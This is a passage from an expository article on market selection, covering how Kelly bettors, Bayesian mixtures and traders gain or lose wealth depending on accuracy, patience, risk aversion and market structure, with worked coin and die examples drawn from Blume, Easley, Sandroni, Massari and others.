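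A small starting share delays the correct predictor's takeover and adds to the mixture's total loss. Cutting the share from a thousandth to a millionth lengthens the wait by 343 tosses and raises the maximum added loss from 6.91 to 13.8. A nearly correct rival makes the wait much longer but leaves this maximum unchanged, because each round spent relying on that rival adds very little loss. A mixture used only for forecasting can therefore include many unlikely predictors, since starting a million with equal shares adds at most 13.8 to its total loss. The right predictor may still take a long time to gain control, which matters to anyone who cares which predictor is in control.

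A predictor that starts with no money gets no guarantee, since ln(1/0) is infinite. The same problem arises when a bettor spreads money evenly over a continuous range of beliefs, because each belief then has a share of zero. But beliefs close to the right one do almost as well, so the delay depends on how much money starts near the right one. Orabona studies this for a bettor testing whether a payoff is fair without knowing in which direction, or by how much, it might be unfair. If the payoff is only slightly unfair, the right stake is tiny. An even spread puts little money on tiny stakes, so it can need more observations than a spread concentrated around them, by an arbitrarily large factor.

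### Regret and survival

Easley and colleagues show that the economist's question of whether a trader survives is closely related to the computer scientist's usual question of how much regret a learner has. They measure regret against the best fixed stake in hindsight. If the 0.6 coin lands heads 65 times in 100 tosses, that stake is 65 per cent on heads every time. Nobody could have reliably chosen it in advance, and even a bettor who knew the true probability would have a regret of 0.53 on that sequence. Over long runs, such a bettor's expected regret is about 0.5 for a coin and (*S* − 1)/2 for a draw with *S* possible outcomes.

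Two traders in the same market face the same benchmark. When one subtracts their regrets, it cancels, just as the price did:

ln(*i*'s wealth ÷ *j*'s wealth) = *j*'s regret − *i*'s regret + starting log ratio

This is true at every date, however the traders choose their stakes. A trader who starts with the same wealth as a rival but has 3 units more regret ends up with about a twentieth of the rival's money.

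Easley and colleagues say that a trader survives if its share of wealth stays above some positive constant in the long run, and vanishes if its share goes to zero. The formula implies that a trader survives only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a fixed amount. Even when regret grows slowly, a constant factor matters. If one trader's regret grows as ln *T* over *T* rounds and another's as 2 ln *T*, the second trader's wealth relative to the first's falls in proportion to 1/*T*, so the second trader vanishes.

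Some traders do neither under these definitions. On a fair coin, predictors at 0.6 and 0.4 are equally wrong, so the log ratio has zero drift and wanders up and down without limit. Each predictor's share comes close to both one and zero infinitely often. Massari (2017) counts both as survivors in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, where a trader survives unless its share converges to zero.

Massari uses a market of this kind to show that comparing traders in pairs can fail to reveal that one of them is vanishing. In the example, a third trader always copies whichever of the other two is currently richer. Each time the lead changes, the copier has just bet with the old leader, so it falls behind the new one by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The lead changes infinitely often, so these losses ruin the copier. Yet neither of the other two beats the copier permanently, because whenever one of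 them is far behind, the copier has been gaining on it by betting with the other. Massari's condition instead compares each trader with the whole market. Among equally patient traders, one vanishes if and only if its beliefs are less accurate than a Bayesian mixture of everyone's beliefs.

### Why low regret can still mean ruin

Computer scientists say that a learner has no regret if its average regret per round goes to zero. The best algorithms for this problem guarantee that, on any sequence of outcomes, total regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. Even with this stronger guarantee, a learner's share of the wealth in a competitive market can still go to zero.

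The most dangerous competitor is a Bayesian who considers a finite number of models, one of which is true. This Bayesian is equivalent to a group of bettors, one for each model, so its wealth is the sum of theirs. If the true model has a prior weight of one third, the Bayesian always has at least a third of the wealth it would have had by knowing the truth from the start. Its regret therefore never exceeds that of a fully informed bettor by more than ln 3. Easley and colleagues conclude that this Bayesian survives against every rival that cannot see the future, and drives out any rival whose regret keeps growing.

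One learner with logarithmic regret starts with its money spread evenly over every possible bias of the coin. With enough tosses, it learns the true bias of 0.6 to any desired accuracy. Suppose it competes with a bettor who knew the bias from the start and began with the same amount of money, and that exactly 60 per cent of the tosses are heads.

| Tosses | Learner's wealth as a percentage of the informed bettor's |
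|---|---|
| 100 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12% |

After a million tosses the learner has lost only 6.7 log units more than the informed bettor, or 0.0000067 per toss. No practical test of its forecasts would detect that difference, yet the learner has almost none of the money. Its relative wealth falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, which is slow compared with the exponential fall for a predictor with a fixed wrong belief. The learner's relative wealth falls faster when there are more quantities to estimate, as Blume and Easley had already found in their work on survival.

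Two Bayesians who both include the true model can share the market indefinitely. In a simulation by Easley and colleagues, one trader has three equally weighted models and the other has the same three plus a fourth, wrong model. The true model's starting weight is 1/3 for the first trader and 1/4 for the second. Once both have learned, their wealth stays in the ratio of those weights, 4 to 3, so they hold 57 and 43 per cent of the market. The second trader never recovers the wealth it lost in the early rounds by giving weight to the fourth model. In another of their simulations, a Bayesian drives out a learner using UCB, a standard no-regret algorithm, even though both consider the same three models.

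### How long a slightly wrong predictor lasts

A predictor with a small permanent error eventually loses to any rival that learns the truth, but it may be rich for a long time first. Let ε be the size of the error. For a coin this is the difference between the predictor's probability of heads and the true one. (With more outcomes, Easley and colleagues use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.)

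The expected extra log loss from a small error grows with the square of the error. Expected log loss is lowest at the true probability, and a smooth curve is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small error adds very little loss. By Pinsker's inequality, the relative entropy, which is the expected extra loss per round, is at least 2ε² for an error of ε. After *T* rounds, a predictor with that error has therefore lost at least 2ε²*T* more on average than a fully informed bettor.

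The wrong predictor falls behind when this loss exceeds what its rival has lost while learning. If the rival's regret is constant, the crossing point comes when 2ε²*T* equals a constant, so *T* is proportional to 1/ε². The coin with the 999-to-1 start followed the same rule, with the rival's head start as the constant. If the rival's regret keeps growing, the wrong predictor stays ahead longer. The table gives the approximate number of rounds for which the wrong predictor holds more than half the money, assuming equal starting wealth and, for each error size, the error that loses the least.

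| Competitor's regret beyond that of an informed bettor | Rounds if ε = 0.1 | Rounds if ε = 0.01 | Upper bound from Easley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5,000 | of order 1/ε² |
| ln *T* | 280 | 54,500 | of order 1/ε³ |
| √*T* | 2,500 | 25 million | of order 1/ε⁴ |

The bound in the middle row is loose. For small errors, solving 2ε²*T* = ln *T* gives *T* of roughly (1/ε²) ln(1/ε), which grows more slowly than 1/ε³ as ε shrinks. All three rows compare expected regrets, so the crossing point in any single run will vary with luck.

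The times also depend on the actual size of the competitor's regret, which is harder to determine than its growth rate. The published guarantees for learning algorithms are mostly worst-case limits, and Easley and colleagues describe the expected regret in a market as an open problem. One of their simulations shows how much the size can matter. The true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and a Bayesian whose closest model is 0.8 and 0.2 competes with a UCB learner that has the correct model among its options. The Bayesian held at least half the wealth about half the time during the first 10,000 rounds, although from the table, one might expect its error of 0.1 to end its lead after a few hundred.

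A predictor with a fixed belief of 0.8 loses about 280 log units of wealth over 10,000 rounds, so the UCB learner must have lost comparable amounts while it was trying out bad models. In the second half of the million-round simulation, the UCB learner held nearly all the money nearly all the time. A predictor that immediately settles on a slightly wrong belief can thus set the market's forecasts for thousands of rounds while a rival that will eventually be right is still losing money on its experiments.

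## Blume and Easley on which traders survive

So far every bettor has bet all their money in each round and, with few exceptions, divided it in proportion to their beliefs. In an economy, people spend part of their wealth, some save more than others, and a cautious person bets less than a bold one with the same beliefs. Blume and Easley asked which traders survive when saving and caution differ between traders. Their work and that of the economist Alvaro Sandroni showed that, for a large class of economies, the answer depends on one number per trader that combines patience and accuracy.

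In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) distinguish three ways a market can predict well. Its prices can balance the different beliefs of its traders, traders can learn from prices what others know, or money can flow to the traders with the best forecasts. The survival results concern only the flow of money. They assume that traders may learn from past outcomes but infer nothing from one another. Blume and Easley defend this assumption for developed financial markets, where people may trade much faster than they learn from each other. They think it is less suited to a slow market such as housing in Ithaca, New York.

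### Fixed rules for betting and saving

In their 1992 paper, Blume and Easley gave each trader one rule for how much to save and another for dividing the savings among Arrow securities, rather than deriving these choices from the trader's preferences. The trader whose wealth share has the fastest expected growth wins. A trader is sure to win by saving at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and being the only one to divide the savings according to the true probabilities.

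Sandroni (2000) points out in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that when nobody does this, the traders who prosper most are not necessarily those who predict best.

For example, suppose two traders bet on the 0.6 coin and save the same fraction of their wealth. One is a Kelly bettor who believes the coin is fair and starts with nearly all the money, so the price stays close to 0.5. The other knows the true probability but is bolder than a Kelly bettor, with a risk aversion γ of 0.25, where logarithmic utility has γ = 1. At even odds, the bold trader stakes (0.6/0.4)^(1/γ), or about 5.06, times as much on heads as on tails, which puts 83.5 per cent of their savings on heads.

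The bold trader bets as if the probability were 0.835. The relative entropy of that belief is 0.156, against 0.020 for the trader who thinks the coin is fair. The bold trader's log wealth relative to the rival's therefore falls by 0.136 per period on average, even though only the bold trader knows the odds.

Sandroni changed one assumption by letting traders choose how much to save. Among traders with the same discount factor, those who predict accurately prosper most, the others lose everything in the long run, and prices come to reflect correct expectations. Sandroni proved this for an economy of "Lucas trees", a standard model in which the assets resemble a fixed stock of fruit trees with uncertain harvests. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley extended the result to every efficient allocation of a bounded economy, allowed traders to differ in patience,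 and compared different kinds of Bayesian learner.

### The economy

In each period, one of a finite number of states occurs. The traders live forever and consume a single good in the period it arrives. Each trader receives some of the good every period, and the amount may depend on the state. The total across traders always lies between a fixed positive minimum and a fixed maximum.

Traders differ in their beliefs about which states will occur, their discount factors β, and their payoff functions *u*. A trader with β = 0.96 values a unit of utility next period at 96 per cent of a unit now. The payoff function gives the utility of consuming a certain amount in one period. Each trader aims to maximise their expected total discounted utility under their own beliefs.

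Blume and Easley assume that marginal utility, the extra utility from consuming slightly more, falls as consumption rises and grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Traders therefore plan to consume something in every state they consider possible. Logarithmic utility has this property, and so do the utility functions mentioned above for bolder and more cautious traders.

Markets are complete, so in every period traders can buy an Arrow security for each state that might come next. The result is the same as if they met once at the start and signed contracts for delivery at every date after every possible history.

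Each trader has beliefs about whole sequences of states, which allows for learning. Blume and Easley show that any rule for forecasting the next state from past ones matches some belief about whole sequences. Assuming that traders are Bayesian therefore rules out very little, and an observer could not refute the assumption from a trader's forecasts without knowing something about the trader's prior. The model excludes traders who give zero probability to something that can happen, but they would be ruined anyway.

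In these papers a trader vanishes if their consumption goes to zero and survives otherwise, so someone who is almost ruined again and again but always recovers counts as a survivor.

### From efficiency to a survival index

An allocation is efficient if no change would make one trader better off without making another worse off, with each trader judging by their own beliefs. With complete markets, every competitive equilibrium is efficient, so Blume and Easley could study efficient allocations instead of solving for prices, which is difficult for most utility functions.

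Every efficient allocation maximises a weighted sum of the traders' utilities for some fixed set of weights λ. Consider one particular history of *t* periods. Giving trader *i* slightly more of the good after that history raises the sum at the rate

λᵢ × βᵢᵗ × *p*ᵢ(history) × *u*ᵢ′(*c*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ(history) is the probability that trader *i* gave to that history at the start, and *u*ᵢ′(*c*ᵢ) is the marginal utility of trader *i*'s consumption. This quantity has to be equal for all traders. If it were higher for one of them, moving some of the good to that trader would raise the sum. Economists call this equality the first-order condition.

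Setting the expressions for traders *i* and *j* equal and rearranging gives

*u*ᵢ′(*c*ᵢ) ÷ *u*ⱼ′(*c*ⱼ) = (λⱼ ÷ λᵢ) × (βⱼ ÷ βᵢ)ᵗ × *p*ⱼ(history) ÷ *p*ᵢ(history)

With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is one divided by consumption, so the left side is *j*'s consumption divided by *i*'s. If the two traders are also equally patient, the equation becomes Bayes' rule for the ratio of two weights. It thus extends the betting pool to traders with other utility functions and different degrees of patience.

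Now suppose that the states are independent draws with fixed true probabilities and that each trader has a fixed belief about them. Taking logarithms turns the equation into

ln(*i*'s marginal utility ÷ *j*'s marginal utility) = constant + *t* × (*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ) + noise

with

*s*ᵢ = ln βᵢ − relative entropy of *i*'s belief.

Blume and Easley call *s*ᵢ the survival index. It is always negative, because β is below one and relative entropy is never below zero. As in the betting pool, the noise grows only with the square root of *t*, so the drift determines the outcome in the long run.

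If *j* has the higher index, the ratio of *i*'s marginal utility to *j*'s grows without limit. Because *j* can never consume more than the economy's maximum total, *j*'s marginal utility can't fall below its value at that level of consumption. So *i*'s marginal utility must grow without limit, which means that *i*'s consumption goes to zero.

This proves that a trader vanishes with probability one if anyone else in the economy has a higher survival index. If one trader has the highest index and total endowment is constant, prices converge to that trader's beliefs, even if they are wrong. The case where several traders tie for the highest index requires a separate analysis.

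The states don't have to be independent draws. If the probabilities of the next state depend on the current one, the index averages relative entropy across states, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose a trader believes 0.3 when the truth is 0.6, but only in a state that occurs one day in ten, and is right on all other days. That trader's average relative entropy is 0.019. A trader who believes 0.5 instead of 0.6 every day has an average of 0.020, so the rare large mistake lowers the index about as much as the small daily one.

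An efficient arrangement can leave some traders with nothing, and Blume and Easley explain this by what each trader is willing to sell. Someone who is sure the coin is fair considers it impossible that heads will come up 60 per cent of the time in the long run. At the start, they would give up all their consumption in such futures for more in the futures they expect. If the true probability of heads is 0.6, they have sold all the consumption they would have had in the long run. The arrangement is efficient only in the sense that both sides welcomed the trade.

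### Why attitude to risk drops out

The payoff function does not appear in the survival index. It determines how quickly a trader's consumption responds to the ratio of marginal utilities, so it affects how fast the loser declines but not who loses. For traders with constant relative risk aversion, the loser's log consumption eventually falls each period by the gap between the indices divided by the loser's γ. If a Kelly bettor believes that the 0.6 coin is fair and competes with an equally patient trader who knows the truth, the bettor's consumption eventually halves about every 34 periods. With γ = 4, halving takes about 138 periods.

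The same calculation shows why Sandroni's change let the bold trader survive. Suppose both traders in the earlier example have a discount factor of 0.75 and choose their own savings, while the rival is still rich enough to set prices. The rival has logarithmic utility and saves 75 per cent of their wealth. The bold trader finds a bet on heads at 0.5 so attractive that they save about 93 per cent.

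The bold trader's stakes still reduce their wealth growth by 0.136 per period relative to the rival, but the extra saving adds ln(0.931/0.75), or 0.216. The net gain is 0.080, four times the rival's error of 0.020, as expected with γ = 0.25. Boldness is therefore harmful when saving rates are fixed but profitable when this trader can choose how much to save.

This argument requires the upper limit on total endowment. In an economy that grows without limit, the winner's marginal utility can also fall to zero, and the shape of the utility functions can then affect who survives.

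Even in a bounded economy, risk attitudes can change the order in which the losers decline. Massari gives an example with a fair coin and two equally patient traders. One has logarithmic utility and believes the probability of heads is 0.6. The other believes it is 0.7 and is much more cautious, with γ = 5. If they are alone in the market, the trader who believes 0.7 vanishes, as the index predicts.

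Massari then adds a trader with correct beliefs, who eventually takes everything. The log consumption of the trader at 0.6 now falls by 0.020 per period. That of the trader at 0.7 falls by only 0.017, which is their error of 0.087 divided by 5. The trader at 0.7 therefore becomes richer than the trader at 0.6, by a growing margin, despite having worse forecasts. Relative wealth is a poor guide to who predicts better among traders who are all being driven out of the market, unless they have the same attitude to risk and the same patience.

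### Patience against accuracy

Because the index adds patience and accuracy, a patient trader can survive even with wrong beliefs. The table compares three traders who bet on the 0.6 coin.

| Belief | Discount factor | Log of discount factor | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (correct) | 0.96 | −0.041 | 0 | −0.041 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | −0.010 | 0.020 | −0.030 |
| 0.6 (correct) | 0.98 | −0.020 | 0 | −0.020 |

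If only the first two traders are present, the one who believes the coin is fair ends up with all the wealth, and the price of heads converges to 0.5, even though the other trader knows the true probability. Adding the third trader reverses this. The trader who believes 0.5 is more patient than the third, but not by enough to make up for the error in that belief. A trader with correct beliefs and a discount factor above about 0.970 beats one with a belief of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99.

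If the first two traders both have logarithmic utility, the correct trader saves 96 per cent of their wealth each period and the mistaken trader saves 99 per cent. Heads multiplies the correct trader's wealth relative to the mistaken trader's by (0.96/0.99) × (0.6/0.5), or 1.164. Tails multiplies it by (0.96/0.99) × (0.4/0.5), or 0.776. The correct trader does better on their bets on average, but spending more reduces their relative wealth by about 3 per cent each period. The average log change in their relative wealth is −0.0106 per period.

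The correct trader's wealth declines slowly relative to the other's, with a lot of noise. If the two start with equal wealth, the correct trader typically has half as much as the other after 65 periods and 1 per cent as much after 433. The correct trader still has about a 13 per cent chance of being ahead at that point, and the chance does not fall to 1 per cent until about period 1,900. Someone who watched only the first few hundred periods could easily misjudge which trader would end up richer.

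Even with a larger error, the mistaken trader could outlast the correct one. If their discount factors are 0.99 and 0.96 respectively, the mistaken trader would do so with any belief between 0.477 and 0.715.

How much patience matters also depends on how often people bet. If the discount factors of 0.96 and 0.99 are annual, the difference in patience is worth 0.031 a year. That outweighs the error of 0.020 if there is one toss a year, but with two tosses the error would add up to 0.040 a year and the correct trader would win. In a market where people can bet on many independent events each year, only a trader with a very small error could survive on patience alone.

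Bayes' rule has no counterpart to differences in patience. Adding one to a mixture would mean penalizing every hypothesis each round, whatever the outcome, and some more heavily than others. The weights would then measure accuracy minus the penalty, and the mixture could settle permanently on a hypothesis that the data were sufficient to reject.

### Traders who all learn the truth

Suppose next that all the traders are equally patient, and that each is a Bayesian with a smooth prior over a continuous range of models that includes the true one. Blume and Easley found that, although all of these traders eventually make correct forecasts, which of them survive depends on how many parameters each has to estimate.

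Their argument uses a standard result from statistics. After *t* observations, the log loss of a Bayesian who estimates *d* parameters exceeds that of someone who knew the truth all along by

(*d*/2) ln *t* + constant + a random amount that does not keep growing.

The constant depends on how much prior weight the trader put near the truth and on how well the data distinguish between neighbouring parameter values. A difference in the constant makes one trader richer than another by a fixed factor, whereas the first term keeps growing. So if one trader estimates more parameters than another, the gap between their losses grows without limit, and the trader with more parameters vanishes.

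Treating the Bayesian as a crowd of bettors, one for each value of the parameters, shows where (*d*/2) ln *t* comes from. After *t* tosses of a coin, the data locate its bias to within roughly 1/√*t*. Bettors much further from the truth have lost nearly everything. The crowd's remaining wealth comes from those within 1/√*t* of the truth, and with one parameter their share of the original money is proportional to 1/√*t*. With *d* parameters, a bettor has to be close on every one, so the share is proportional to (1/√*t*)ᵈ, or *t*^(−*d*/2), whose logarithm is −(*d*/2) ln *t*.

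Suppose two traders bet on rolls of a fair die. One assumes, correctly, that the faces from one to five are equally likely, and estimates only the probability of a six. The other assumes nothing about the faces and estimates five probabilities (the sixth follows because all six add up to one). Both start with the same wealth, spread evenly over the possibilities they consider. The table shows what happens if every face comes up equally often.

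| Rolls | Wealth of the trader with five unknowns, as a percentage of the other's | Average gap in log loss per roll |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.4% | 0.072 |
| 600 | 0.016% | 0.015 |
| 6,000 | 0.00016% | 0.002 |

The wealth ratio falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*² because the traders differ by four parameters. The average gap per roll shrinks towards zero.

Some measures of accuracy can miss a gap that grows this slowly. Massari points out that Sandroni compared traders by their *average* expected error per period. That average goes to zero for both Bayesians, so it can't separate them. Blume and Easley (2006) instead added up the expected errors over time, which does reveal the gap, but this measure is also flawed. In *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, Massari (2013) gave a counterexample to one of their theorems, which gave a sufficient condition for a trader to vanish.

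The 2006 condition gives the wrong answer for the copier who follows the richer of two traders, one forecasting 0.6 and the other 0.4 on a fair coin. The copier is as wrong as the traders whenever one is ahead, but exactly right when they are level, because the copier then averages their forecasts. The copier's expected errors therefore add up to less than either trader's, so the condition implies that the copier wins, although the copier is in fact ruined.

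According to Massari, the summed measure can mislead only when the gap in log loss grows more slowly than *t*. This doesn't affect the theorem about the survival index, where the gap grows in proportion to *t*. The gap between Bayesians grows only as ln *t*, so the measure could mislead there. But the derivation in Blume and Easley's 2008 survey compares the probabilities that the traders gave to the observed history, so it doesn't rely on adding up expected errors.

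### Simplicity

The result can partly be read as a form of Occam's razor, with the market favouring simple theories. Among Bayesians who spread their money smoothly over a range containing the truth, those with fewer parameters do better, and no choice of smooth prior makes up for an extra parameter in the long run.

The trader with one unknown wins on the fair die because it assumes the first five faces are equally likely, and they are. Suppose instead that the die shows a one 20 per cent of the time and a two 13.3 per cent of the time, with the other faces still at one sixth. The assumption now costs the trader 0.0067 per roll, and no amount of data will correct it. If the faces come up in exactly these proportions, the trader with one unknown stays ahead for about 1,600 rolls and then loses everything to the trader with five.

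Easley and colleagues point out that a Bayesian who spreads money evenly over a suitable *d*-dimensional range has a regret of at most *d* ln *T* after *T* rounds, even if the outcomes follow no steady process. The extra parameters can thus serve as a kind of insurance, but they make the trader learn more slowly.

The number of parameters is also different from the number or complexity of the models. Starting with a million equally weighted models, one of them true, adds at most 13.8 to a Bayesian's log loss, however complicated the models are. Estimating a single unknown number eventually adds more than that, but only after around a trillion rounds, when (1/2) ln *t* passes 13.8. Over any realistic length of time, it adds much less.

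A trader also doesn't have to choose between a simple range and a flexible one. Someone who bets on the die could give half their money to the theory with one unknown and half to the theory with five. They would then always have at least half as much as if they had put everything on whichever theory turned out better. Such a trader survives against both of the original traders, whether or not the die is fair. Blume and Easley's result doesn't apply here because this prior isn't smooth. It puts half the money on a thin slice of the full range. A trader who keeps a fixed share of their money on the simple theory therefore loses little by also considering a complicated one.

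## When accurate predictors lose

The survival results assume a bounded economy with complete markets, a fixed set of traders who choose their own savings, and prices that no single trader can move. When one of these assumptions fails, the traders who predict best can lose money to the others. Some of these failures have a counterpart in a Bayesian mixture, but others come from traders saving, trading or dying, which have no equivalent there.

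### Knowing the odds and betting too much

A gambler who knows the odds can still lose nearly everything by staking too much, as happened with the 40 per cent stake on the 0.6 coin. If they stake half their wealth on heads at even odds, their expected wealth grows by 10 per cent a toss, but their typical wealth shrinks by about 3.3 per cent. A Kelly bettor's expected wealth grows by only 4 per cent a toss, but their typical wealth grows by 2 per cent.

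Like the bold trader with a fixed saving rate, this gambler bets as if their belief were more extreme than it is, in this case 0.75. A Kelly bettor who wrongly thinks the coin is fair would eventually take all the gambler's money, because the relative entropy is 0.020 for the bettor's belief and 0.054 for a belief of 0.75.

A forecasting model in a mixture may have excellent information but assign 75 per cent to events that happen 60 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule updates the model's weight using the probabilities it assigns, not the information behind them, so it can lose its weight to a model that uses no information and always assigns 50 per cent.

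### The dispute over noise traders

Noise traders trade on signals that carry no information about an asset's value. DeLong, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued in two papers, from 1990 and 1991, that such traders can influence prices and persist. In the first paper's model, noise traders take more risk than informed traders and can earn higher expected returns. But the model fixes the number of noise traders, so it cannot show whether they would survive. Blume and Easley add that high expected returns don't ensure survival, and the gambler who stakes half is an example.

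DeLong and colleagues addressed survival in their 1991 paper, where noise traders underestimate the risk of individual assets and therefore take too much of it. Each of these traders will probably do badly, but DeLong and colleagues argued that a lucky few grow rich fast enough to increase the group's share of wealth.

Blume and Easley examined this argument in a simpler model, where every trader bets on a separate coin. For example, a group of gamblers might each stake half their wealth on their own 0.6 coin, while an equally large group of Kelly bettors each stake 20 per cent. If both groups were infinitely large, their average wealth would equal its expected value, which grows by 10 per cent a toss for the gamblers and 4 per cent for the Kelly bettors, so the gamblers would end up with all the money. But if the groups are finite, each gambler's wealth eventually becomes negligible next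 to each Kelly bettor's, so the gamblers' total wealth becomes negligible too.

The answer depends on whether the number of traders or the number of tosses goes to infinity first. DeLong and colleagues take the number of traders to infinity first. Blume and Easley call the result a mathematical artefact, since real economies have finitely many traders and the question is about the long run.

The Kelly bettors can still take longer to overtake a large group of gamblers. The gamblers' expected wealth comes mostly from sequences with about 82 per cent heads. The chance of such a sequence falls by about 10 per cent with each extra toss, so a group of *N* gamblers will probably include one for only about (ln *N*)/0.110 tosses, which is 63 tosses for a thousand gamblers and 125 for a million. After that, the group's total wealth falls behind its expected value, but with a thousand people on each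 side, the Kelly bettors typically need a few hundred tosses to catch up.

Blume and Easley also object that the 1991 model takes prices as given, so its traders aren't really trading with each other. If the gamblers held nearly all the money in a pool on a single coin, they would push the price of heads up to 0.75. A Kelly bettor who knew the true probability would then gain on them by 0.054 log units a toss.

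The argument about a lucky few doesn't apply to a Bayesian mixture, because every hypothesis is updated on the same outcomes. A thousand copies of one hypothesis gain or lose weight by the same factor, so they act like a single copy with a thousand times the weight.

### Betting less than Kelly

Many gamblers find Kelly betting too volatile and stake only a fixed fraction κ of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as full Kelly betting with a belief moved towards the price:

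revised belief = κ × own belief + (1 − κ) × price

For example, at a price of 0.5, a Kelly bettor who assigns a probability of 0.8 stakes a net 60 per cent of their wealth. With κ = 0.25 they stake 15 per cent, the same as a full Kelly bettor who assigns 0.575.

This is reasonable for a bettor who thinks the market price may reflect information they lack. If the bettor has seen 10 tosses of a coin and thinks the price is based on 30 other tosses, a Bayesian calculation gives κ = 10/40. Deferring to the crowd is often wise. In the online contest ProbabilitySports, the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7 per cent of participants.

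Fractional bettors have less influence on the price, which becomes the average of beliefs weighted by wealth times κ. If two people are equally rich, and one uses κ = 0.2 while the other bets the full Kelly amount, the first person's belief has weight 1/6 and the second's has weight 5/6.

When everyone uses the same κ, the wealth equation in Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, implies that

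new share = (1 − κ) × old share + κ × Bayesian posterior weight.

A mixture could use this rule too, by making only part of each Bayesian update. In the long run, this makes its forecasts less steady. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated their simulation of 100 bettors with κ set to 0.2. The price kept fluctuating after the observed frequency of the event had settled. It closely followed a discounted frequency, in which each round counts 0.96 times as much as the one after it. They chose 0.96 by hand to fit the simulation.

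The formula for the shares explains why past rounds fade. Count the outcome as one if the event happens and zero if it doesn't. Each round then moves the price towards the outcome by this fraction of the distance:

κ × (wealth-weighted variance of beliefs) ÷ (price × (1 − price))

With full Kelly betting, wealth collects around the best beliefs, so its variance across beliefs shrinks and the price moves less and less. With κ = 0.2, wealth stays more spread out. If it were spread evenly over beliefs from 0 to 1, each outcome would move a price of 0.5 by 6.7 per cent of the distance to that outcome. A discount factor of 0.96 corresponds to a move of 4 per cent.

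Fractional betting can also keep a less accurate trader in the market permanently. Let the true probability be 0.5, and let one trader believe 0.3 and the other 0.8. With full Kelly betting, the trader at 0.3 ends up with all the money. Now let both use κ = 0.4. When the trader at 0.3 has nearly all the money, the price is close to 0.3, and the other trader bets as if they believed 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, which is the true probability, so the poorer trader gains. When the trader at 0.8 has nearly all the money, the trader at 0.3 bets as if they believed 0.6, which is closer to the truth than 0.8, so the poorer trader gains again.

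Neither trader can eliminate the other, and the price moves back and forth between their beliefs forever. Bottazzi and Giachini prove that this happens only if the two beliefs lie on opposite sides of the truth and the fractions are small enough.

Averaging the price over time doesn't generally recover the true probability either. In one of Bottazzi and Giachini's examples, the true probability is 0.2, the traders believe 0.1 and 0.32, and κ is 0.96. The price averages 0.319, which is further from 0.2 than the first trader's belief. But when measured by relative entropy, the average price is always closer to the truth than either belief. An earlier simulation study by Kets and colleagues suggested that the average price equals the truth. Bottazzi and Giachini find that this holds only in the limit as κ goes to zero, which would require traders to be implausibly cautious.

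They also consider a trader who adopts the last round's price as their belief. In their calculations, someone too poor to affect the price makes money this way. But if there are only two traders and one copies the price, the price moves steadily to the other's belief, even if the copier originally knew the true probability.

A trader's survival is not evidence that their beliefs influence the market. A trader with κ = 0 never bets, so they keep their share of the money whatever happens but have no influence on the price. Blume and Easley describe a similar result by the economist Condie about traders who judge each bet by the least favourable of several probabilities. If total wealth is constant and the truth is among those probabilities, such traders can survive alongside someone with correct beliefs, but they don't affect prices in the long run.

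### Bettors who can move the price

The predictor at 0.8 in the earlier coin example owned half the money and could gain by putting less than 80 per cent of it on heads. To see how this depends on wealth, suppose a bettor with wealth *W* and belief *p* stakes *x* on heads and the rest on tails, while the others stake *A* on heads and *B* on tails. The bettor's expected log wealth is highest when

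*pA* ÷ [*x*(*x* + *A*)] = (1 − *p*)*B* ÷ [(*W* − *x*)(*W* − *x* + *B*)].

The table gives the solution for a bettor who believes 0.8 when the others divide their money evenly.

| Bettor's share of all the money | Part of their wealth that they stake on heads |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 80.0% |
| 10% | 78.1% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 67.5% |
| close to 100% | 66.7% |

Richer bettors shade their stakes more, up to a limit. As a bettor's share approaches 100 per cent, the ratio of their stakes approaches the square root of the product of their own odds and the others' odds. Here that is √(4 × 1), or two to one.

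Shading increases the bettor's expected log wealth in that round, but it also reduces the other bettors' losses. If 0.8 is correct and the bettor has half the money, their wealth grows relative to the others' by 0.175 log units a round when they stake 71.9 per cent on heads, compared with 0.193 when they stake 80 per cent.

A rich bettor who shades can even lose wealth share to a small competitor with worse information. Stakes of 71.9 per cent have a relative entropy of 0.017, whereas a small Kelly bettor who believes the probability is 0.75 has a relative entropy of only 0.007.

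A fixed hypothesis in a mixture can't do any of this, because its probabilities don't depend on its weight. The problem could arise only if a mixture's components could choose what to report.

### Bets that the market does not offer

When the racecourse offered bets on only one horse, the incomplete market kept money from moving to the better predictor. Blume and Easley give an example in which money moves to the worse predictor.

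Two traders can save only by buying a single asset from a third person. The asset doubles their money each period. One trader knows this, while the other always expects it to triple their money. Both have a risk aversion γ of 0.5 and a discount factor of about 0.354. With γ below one, people save more when they expect a higher return, so the correct trader saves a quarter of their wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths.

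Both savers earn the same actual return, so the optimist's wealth grows by a factor of 1.5 each period relative to the correct trader's. If they are equally rich in period 1, the correct trader's share of their combined wealth in period *t* is

1 ÷ (1 + 1.5^(*t* − 1)).

It falls to 40 per cent in period 2, 2.5 per cent in period 10 and 0.05 per cent in period 20.

Optimism helps here only because γ is below one. With logarithmic utility, both traders would save the same fraction and their shares would stay the same. With γ above one, the optimist would save less than the correct trader and lose.

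The correct trader struggles because they can't bet against the optimist's forecast. Blume and Easley refer to a more complicated version of the example in which adding the missing security makes the optimist vanish. They also cite work by Beker and Chattopadhyay on an economy where people can trade only money and one risky asset. A trader is often driven out of that economy, but beliefs don't determine which one.

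Part of this carries over to mixtures. A learner that records only whether the first horse won can't distinguish hypotheses that disagree only about the other horses, so their relative weights don't change. But hypotheses don't save, so saving can't shift weight toward less accurate ones.

### Growing and shrinking economies

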